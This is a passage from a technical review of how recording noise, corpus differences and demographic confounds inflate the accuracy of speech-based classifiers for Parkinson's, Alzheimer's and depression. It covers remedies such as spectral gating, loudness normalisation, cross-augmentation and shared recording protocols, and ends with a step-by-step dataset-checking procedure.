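Kopar, Gijsen and colleagues (2026), in *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?*, tried to separate the causes of a drop in accuracy when classifying Parkinson's disease. Their corpora had patients and controls of similar ages, so a classifier could not easily use age as a shortcut. Balanced accuracy fell by an average of 1.9 points when they tested on a second take by the same speakers, and by 12.5 points when they moved between clean and noisy Spanish recordings. It fell by 16.3 points when they moved between Spanish, German and Czech.

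The 12.5 points can't all be attributed to noise, because the noisy recordings came from a different group of 40 people. The Spanish and German patients also differed in disease severity as well as language. On average, the Spanish patients had been diagnosed 10.7 years earlier, and the German patients 0.6 years earlier. A classifier trained on the Spanish patients could miss mild cases in Germany even if it had learned only symptoms of the disease.

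A drop in AUC can be ambiguous even when the participants stay the same. Shukla and colleagues ran their Parkinson's network on an earlier release of Bridge2AI, whose spectrograms divide the sound into 201 frequency bands instead of 60. The AUC fell to 0.618, which they attribute to the different processing because nearly all the participants were also in the later release. But they had also changed the comparison group to include all 381 people without Parkinson's disease, at most 148 of whom could have come from the original control group. Many of the others had different disorders, which may be harder than good health to distinguish from Parkinson's disease.

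Pooling corpora creates another shortcut. Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, combined five corpora in which the share of depressed speakers ranged from 11% to 52%. Scoring each person only by the percentage of depressed speakers in their corpus would give an AUC of 0.697. Classifiers trained on speech had AUCs of 0.63 to 0.73 on the pooled data, but 0.43 to 0.48 on a corpus left out of training.

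When Polak and colleagues made the proportion of depressed speakers equal in every corpus, the gap between the two kinds of test fell from 0.206 to 0.023 for one set of features. Removing about the same number of people without changing the proportions left the gap almost unchanged. The classifiers apparently used the corpus to predict the diagnosis. They could have identified the corpus from the language or the speaking task, as well as from the recording conditions.

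Success on a second corpus is weak evidence if both corpora have the same bias. DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC use the same interview format, so a model that relies on Ellie's follow-up questions could do well on both. The COVID-19 researchers found that in another team's dataset, 84% of infected people had symptoms, compared with 49% of the others, so a classifier that had learned to detect symptoms could succeed there too. A Parkinson's classifier that estimates age will appear accurate on any corpus with young controls. A better test would use controls at least as old as the patients.

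## Removing the noise difference and testing again

If part of a classifier's accuracy comes from a noise difference between patients and controls, that part should disappear when researchers remove the difference and retrain the classifier. Any method of removing the difference therefore also tests whether the classifier relied on it. The result can be hard to interpret, because a method that damages the speech also lowers accuracy, and one that leaves traces of the noise may not lower it enough.

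### How spectral gating works

Liu and colleagues and Jouaiti and Ma both removed noise with noisereduce, a free program that uses spectral gating. It splits the sound into narrow frequency bands and mutes each band whenever the sound in it is quiet enough to be background. *Can audio recordings be used to detect leaks and coughs* (2025), a study of a machine that helps patients cough, describes the main steps:

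1. Compute a spectrogram, which gives the level of each band at each moment.
2. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the noise in each band.
3. Set a threshold for each band from these two numbers. *2-Dimensional spectral gating for denoising bioacoustics recordings* (2026) uses the mean plus one standard deviation.
4. Make a mask that keeps whatever is above the threshold and mutes the rest.
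5. Smooth the mask across neighbouring bands and moments, apply it to the spectrogram, and convert the result back into sound.

Suppose a hum averages 30 dB in one band, with a standard deviation of 3 dB, and the gate's threshold is one standard deviation above the average, at 33 dB. During a pause, the gate mutes most of the hum. When the voice reaches 50 dB in that band, the gate opens and lets through both the voice and the hum. Gating thus removes much more noise from the pauses than from the speech, so a silence test can make gated recordings seem cleaner than they are.

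### Pitt after cleaning

Liu and colleagues applied spectral gating to the Pitt and Mandarin recordings, scaled them to the same peak level, and fine-tuned new classifiers with the same settings as before.

| Recordings | Accuracy before cleaning | Accuracy after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt, whole recordings | 97.2% | 82.0% |
| Pitt, participant's speech | 90.3% | 77.4% |
| Pitt, silence | 98.9% | 63.1% |
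| Mandarin, whole recordings | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Mandarin, participant's speech | 73.5% | 74.8% |
| Mandarin, silence | 57.3% | 58.8% |

They consider the 63.1% comparable to the 61.3% they got from the silences in ADReSSo, but always answering "Alzheimer's" would also score about 63% on Pitt. Ferrer and colleagues recommend dividing a classifier's error rate by that of the best constant answer, so that 1 means the classifier is no better than a program that ignores the recordings. This ratio is about 1.0 for the cleaned Pitt silences and 0.8 for the ADReSSo silences.

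The cleaning may have removed the label information from the Pitt silences. But Liu and colleagues seem to have cleaned the silences as separate files, and a gate mutes most of a file that contains only steady noise. The classifier may instead have had too little sound left to learn from.

The result for whole recordings is more informative. Accuracy fell from 97.2% to 82%, a difference of about 39 of the 255 people, which left it close to the 80.7% from ADReSS. The lost accuracy must have come from something the cleaning removed. Liu and colleagues argue that this was not useful speech, because the same cleaning hardly affected the Mandarin scores. The Mandarin result shows that the software doesn't damage all speech, but it may have damaged more in Pitt, where there was more noise to remove. Still, damage to the speech is unlikely to explain most of the drop. The quiet parts of the speech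 would have to contain enough evidence of dementia to raise accuracy from 82% to 97%, and cleaning the Mandarin recordings caused no similar drop.

We don't know how much of the drop came from gating and how much from scaling the volume, because Liu and colleagues did both at once.

### Five corpora after denoising

Jouaiti and Ma ran noisereduce on their five corpora and trained new classifiers. The table shows how much the F1 score changed, first for whole recordings and then for silence.

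| Corpus | ComParE features | eGeMAPS features | wav2vec 2.0 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | +0.18 / −0.08 | +0.02 / −0.16 | +0.04 / −0.19 |
| DAIC-WOZ | −0.05 / +0.05 | −0.13 / −0.06 | −0.05 / −0.05 |
| Neurovoz | −0.04 / −0.17 | +0.02 / −0.20 | −0.01 / −0.03 |
| MDVR-KCL | −0.14 / +0.35 | 0.00 / +0.01 | 0.00 / +0.08 |
| UCLASS (recording site) | −0.01 / −0.22 | +0.16 / −0.05 | 0.00 / −0.23 |

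The silence scores fell in 11 of 15 comparisons, while the scores for whole recordings fell in only 7. The changes for TORGO and MDVR-KCL, including the largest (a rise of 0.35), come from very few test speakers and probably mean little.

UCLASS is the most useful case because its label is the recording site itself. After denoising, the site was harder to predict from the silences. From the whole recordings, it was at least as easy to predict as before with two of the three feature sets, and almost as easy with the third. We would expect this if denoising removed noise from the silences but left the effects of the room and microphone in the speech. The voices may also have differed between the sites, since the archive includes both children and adults.

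A neural noise-reduction program did no better in *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets*. On ADReSSo, it raised the AUC of wav2vec 2.0 features on non-speech. The team suggests that it made the recording differences clearer, or perhaps the speech that the VAD had missed. On the Chilean recordings, noise reduction alone did not help, but normalising the loudness first brought the non-speech results closer to chance. That dataset has 34 people, so it is hard to know whether the combination would work elsewhere.

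### Making every recording equally loud

Loudness was the most important property for Jouaiti and Ma's TORGO classifier, so they scaled the recordings to the same average power. The F1 score with eGeMAPS features barely changed, from 0.82 to 0.83 on whole recordings and from 0.90 to 0.92 on silence. The classifier could evidently score well without loudness, and it now relied mainly on variation in a vocal resonance and in one of the MFCCs.

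Scaling a recording can't change its SNR, but it can create a difference in background noise between recordings. Suppose a patient and a control speak in the same room, with a background power of 1 in both recordings. The control's speech has a power of 100 and the patient's has a power of 10. If the researchers scale both recordings to a total power of 1, the background power becomes 1/101, or 0.010, for the control and 1/11, or 0.091, for the patient. The patient's pauses now have about nine times as much noise power as the control's. Researchers who normalise loudness should therefore run the silence test before and after normalising.

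### How cleaning can mark the groups

If the patients' room has a louder ventilator than the controls' room, the noise gate sets a higher threshold for the patients' recordings and mutes more of their faint consonants and word endings. The gate removes the hum, but a classifier can now identify the patients by the missing consonants, and their absence may resemble slurred speech.

This can happen even when the noise is the same for everyone. If the software has no separate noise sample, it may estimate the threshold from the whole recording, including the speech. Someone who pauses a lot then gets a lower threshold than someone who talks continuously.

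Spectral subtraction, another noise-removal method, subtracts a fixed amount of energy from each frequency and can produce brief stray tones known as musical noise. *High-Fidelity Noise Reduction with Differentiable Signal Processing* (2023) used gating partly because it produced fewer such artefacts in initial tests.

Amiri and colleagues tested whether cleaning removes a planted shortcut. They took the emotional speech to which they had added a different noise for each emotion, cleaned it with one of two neural enhancement programs, and trained a classifier on the result. CR predicts the clean spectrogram directly, while SB generates clean speech step by step. A classifier trained and tested on the original clean speech had scored 59.3%.

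| SNR before cleaning | Trained on CR, tested on CR | Trained on CR, tested on SB | Trained on SB, tested on SB | Trained on SB, tested on CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 75.4% | 64.1% | 76.1% | 61.8% |
| 10 dB | 85.4% | 61.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| Random, 10 to 20 dB | 79.8% | 64.4% | 76.3% | 69.6% |

When the same program cleaned the training and test recordings, accuracy was between 75 and 85%. Cleaning can't add information about emotion that the original speech lacked, so the classifiers must still have been using the planted noise or its traces. Between 57 and 74% of the extra accuracy from training on the uncleaned noisy recordings remained after cleaning.

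Amiri and colleagues conclude that enhancement introduces artefacts. This is likely, because the classifiers did much better with the program they had trained on. But they also scored above 59.3% with the other program, so part of the cue may be noise that neither program removed. The only clean recordings the study tested were unenhanced. The classifiers scored 28 to 36% on these, but part of that poor result may come from the unfamiliar sound. Running the clean recordings through the programs would help to show how the classifiers perform without the planted noise.

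### Giving both groups both noises

Amiri and Kodrasi take the opposite approach, called cross-augmentation. They add noise from the patients' recordings to the controls' training recordings, and vice versa, so that both groups' training recordings contain both noises.

Let s be speech and n noise, with c for a control and p for a patient. The new recordings are

control: s_c + n_c + a_c·n_p

patient: s_p + n_p + a_p·n_c

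The factors a_c and a_p must make each noise equally strong, relative to the speech, in both recordings. Writing S for speech power and N for noise power, the condition for the control's noise is

S_c / N_c = S_p / (a_p² × N_c), so a_p = √(S_p / S_c)

and the condition for the patient's noise is

S_c / (a_c² × N_p) = S_p / N_p, so a_c = √(S_c / S_p)

The total SNR must also match. This follows automatically if the two noises are uncorrelated, because their powers then add. In both recordings, the total noise power divided by the speech power is

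N_c / S_c + N_p / S_p

Suppose the control's speech has four times the power of the patient's. Then a_c = √4 = 2 and a_p = √(1/4) = 0.5. With noise powers of 0.04 for the control and 0.05 for the patient, the result is:

| | Control's recording | Patient's recording |
|---|---|---|
| Speech power | 4 | 1 |
| Power of the control's noise | 0.04 | 0.5² × 0.04 = 0.01 |
| Power of the patient's noise | 2² × 0.05 = 0.20 | 0.05 |
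| Total noise power | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| SNR before | 20 dB | 13 dB |
| SNR after | 12.2 dB | 12.2 dB |

Both recordings end up noisier than either was at the start, and the cleaner group's SNR falls the most. With the average SNRs estimated for UA-Speech, the controls' recordings would go from 3.7 dB to about −7.9 dB, and the patients' would hardly change from −7.6 dB.

### Known noise and estimated noise

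For real recordings, Amiri and Kodrasi take the noise from the stretches without speech, which they join and repeat until the result is long enough. For each training recording, they take this noise from a random recording in the other group, and they choose a new recording in every round of training.

They tested the method on the Parkinson's recordings to which they had added noise, once using the true noise and speech power (the oracle version) and once using estimates (the practical version). Each cell shows the accuracy on test recordings with the original added noise, then on clean ones.

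| SNR in training | Classifier | Oracle | Practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB for everyone | CNN | 70.5% / 68.3% | 76.3% / 67.4% |
| 20 dB for everyone | wav2vec 2.0 | 78.0% / 77.5% | 86.3% / 77.3% |
| 40 dB for everyone | CNN | 75.9% / 74.6% | 70.8% / 69.7% |
| 40 dB for everyone | wav2vec 2.0 | 81.1% / 81.2% | 82.5% / 82.4% |
| 20 dB controls, 40 dB patients | CNN | 71.5% / 70.3% | 76.7% / 68.2% |
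| 20 dB controls, 40 dB patients | wav2vec 2.0 | 78.5% / 80.0% | 86.2% / 77.6% |

With the true noise, the two scores are nearly equal in every row. The suspicious accuracy disappears, and in the 20 dB and unequal settings the classifiers do much better on clean speech than they did after ordinary training. With estimated noise, the two scores still differ by about nine points in those settings, compared with 28 to 48 points after ordinary training.

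Amiri and Kodrasi found that their estimates of speech power were close to the true values, so they attribute the remaining gap to the estimated noise. PC-GITA recordings contain only very short stretches of pure noise, typically under 20 milliseconds, so a second of noise assembled from them may have about 50 joins. Each group's recordings then contain their own natural noise and a choppy version of the other group's noise, and a classifier can learn the difference.

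The method can also reduce accuracy. At 40 dB, where the noise already had little effect, the CNN's accuracy on clean speech fell from 77.2% with ordinary training to 69.7% with the practical version.

With four emotions, Amiri and colleagues added the noises of the other three classes to every recording. The oracle version again removed the gap between noisy and clean recordings (53.3% and 52.3% at 20 dB). The practical version removed it at 20 dB (48.0% and 47.8%) but not at 10 dB (50.1% and 37.9%). Even the oracle version scored 7 to 14 points lower on clean recordings than the 59.3% achieved by training on clean recordings. One reason may be that four equally strong noises lower the SNR by 6 dB, from 20 to 14 dB or from 10 to 4 dB.

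They also tried adding just one other class's noise at a time, which would keep the SNR higher. Even with the true noise, the classifiers scored 74.3% on noisy recordings at 20 dB and 47.9% on clean ones. The scores differed because the noise still predicted the emotion. If angry speech comes with kitchen noise, for example, every angry recording contains that noise in every round of training, but recordings of the other emotions contain it only a third of the time.

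### Where cross-augmentation can fail

The method assumes steady noise. A phone that rings while someone is talking, for example, may be missing from the estimate. If the VAD misses quiet speech, the researchers will add scraps of patients' voices to the controls' recordings and scraps of controls' voices to the patients' recordings.

It also assumes additive noise, so it can't equalise reverberation or a microphone's frequency response. It would therefore leave much of the reverberation difference that Kopar and colleagues found between patients and controls in the ADReSSo training data.

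Amiri and Kodrasi developed the method with UA-Speech and TORGO in mind but tested it only on noise that had been deliberately added. On a real corpus, researchers could apply cross-augmentation to the test recordings as well. A classifier that still relies on the original noise should then do worse on the altered recordings than on the unaltered ones, although the extra noise would also make the speech harder to analyse.

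### Using only the words

Researchers can avoid recording noise by giving the classifier a transcript made by a person, as *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* recommends. The same team considers speech rate and rhythm safe to use if someone has marked the sounds or syllables by hand. Noise makes automatic alignment and automatic pitch measurement less reliable, and the measured pitch can be half or double the true pitch.

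Using transcripts instead of recordings discards the sound of the voice. This may be acceptable for Alzheimer's disease, which affects what people say, but a transcript contains little of the slurring, hoarseness or loss of volume that dysarthria and Parkinson's disease can cause. Manual transcription takes a lot of work. The speech recognition that Watawana and colleagues used for E-DAIC got about 15% of the participants' words wrong, and such errors can bring information about recording conditions back into the data.

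A transcript can also contain the interviewer's influence, as the prompts in *DAIC-WOZ* showed. This can happen even when the interviewer is fully automatic, as in the E-DAIC test set. There, Watawana and colleagues' Longformer model scored 0.56 using the interviewer's lines and 0.40 using the participant's, though on only 56 interviews. Removing the interviewer's lines helps, but the participant's answers may still reveal which questions came before them. For example, someone who describes a course of therapy was probably asked about it.

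### Features that resist the recording conditions

Ferrer and colleagues recommend features designed by experts to withstand different recording conditions. *Overview of Automatic Speech Analysis and Technologies for Neurodegenerative Disorders* (2025) mentions RASTA-PLP, which describes the spectrum after filtering out components that change very slowly. A microphone strengthens or weakens each frequency by a fixed amount, so the filter removes much of the microphone's effect. It is less effective against noise, which hides some speech sounds more than others.

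A simpler method is to subtract each feature's average over the recording. *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* apparently did this before its silence test, and its classifiers still did better than chance on ADReSSo.

*XPPG-PCA* (Halpern, Tienkamp and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that rates the severity of a speech disorder without using labels in training. It finds the main ways in which speakers differ in their voices and pronunciation. Because the method never receives severity ratings, it can't learn to associate a certain noise with a certain rating. Its scores could still reflect noise if recording conditions were one of the largest differences between speakers. Halpern and colleagues report that the method is robust to noise and dataset shortcuts. It measures severity and doesn't diagnose a disease.

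They also write that traditional hand-designed features often perform poorly and take expertise to develop, and that some, such as small irregularities in pitch and loudness, work only on sustained vowels. A team that chooses such features may lose accuracy without knowing whether the features leave out noise or information about symptoms.

### Recording everyone in the same way

The best solution is to record patients and controls under the same conditions from the start. *HUPA*, a paper on a collection of healthy and disordered Spanish voices, describes a protocol that prevents many of the problems above. Everyone sat in a quiet clinical room with a reverberation time below 0.25 seconds. The team used the same microphone for each person, about 15 centimetres from the mouth, with fixed input gain and no automatic gain control or noise reduction.

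*Making the invisible audible*, a study of the muscle disease myasthenia gravis, set the gain at the start of each session using a standard phrase and then left it unchanged. If each participant speaks that phrase, quiet speakers get a higher gain and therefore louder background noise. Using the same gain for everyone avoids this, but very loud voices may distort and very quiet ones may be hard to hear. The researchers also stopped and repeated a recording, up to twice, if someone coughed in the first five seconds. This removes coughs that could identify a group, but also any that are symptoms.

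Recordings made under a shared protocol can still contain shortcuts. *Continuous-Speech Parkinson's Disease Detection Using Acoustic and Inharmonicity Features* (2026) reports that the Neurovoz team recorded everyone with a headset microphone in a quiet room, with an average SNR of 24.3 dB. Yet Jouaiti and Ma's classifiers did better than guessing on the silent parts. Denoising lowered those scores to between 0.48 and 0.62, but it could have removed either a noise difference or faint speech at the edges of words. The average SNR for the whole corpus doesn't show which, because it doesn't separate the groups.

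New recordings are expensive, and patients may find it hard to travel to one room. A classifier trained only on recordings from one quiet room may also fail elsewhere. Recording in several rooms solves the last two problems, provided that the team records patients and controls in every room, in similar proportions and during the same weeks.

### Testing a new dataset

A team that wants to train a speech classifier on a new dataset can check it in this order:

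1. List the site, room, device, file format, bit rate, recording date and interviewer for each person, along with age, sex and recruitment method. Report the numbers for patients and controls separately. Burkhardt et al. (2024), in *Check Your Audio Data*, provide a tool for finding such biases and try it on two health-related speech databases.
2. Measure noise and reverberation for each group, separately in the training and test data. Report the spread as well as the average, and how many estimates hit the limit of the software.
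3. Set aside a test set of people whose recordings play no part in choosing features or settings. If there are too few people, use nested cross-validation, which makes those choices again within each training set.
4. Calculate the score of the best constant answer and of a model that uses only age, sex and site. Report both next to every result from audio.
5. Train a classifier on the non-speech parts, for example with the toolkit by Gauder and colleagues. Listen to a sample for missed speech and breathing. Report the VAD threshold and the amount of non-speech audio in each group.
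6. Train the main classifier on the speech, and again on the whole recordings. Repeat with several random seeds. To get a confidence interval, draw people at random with replacement, keep all of each person's recordings together, and recalculate the score many times. Treating recordings of the same person as independent would make the interval too narrow.
7. Add a noise difference of known strength to a copy of the data, train a classifier on it, and swap the noises in the test recordings. Report the weakest difference that the test can detect with this number of people.
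8. Apply a remedy, retrain, and repeat steps 5 and 6. Report the scores on silence, speech and whole recordings before and after, including any loss of accuracy. If the team used denoising, a fall in the silence score alone is not enough.
9. Test the final classifier, without retraining it, on patients and controls recorded together somewhere else. Keep the decision threshold fixed, and report the error rate for each group.
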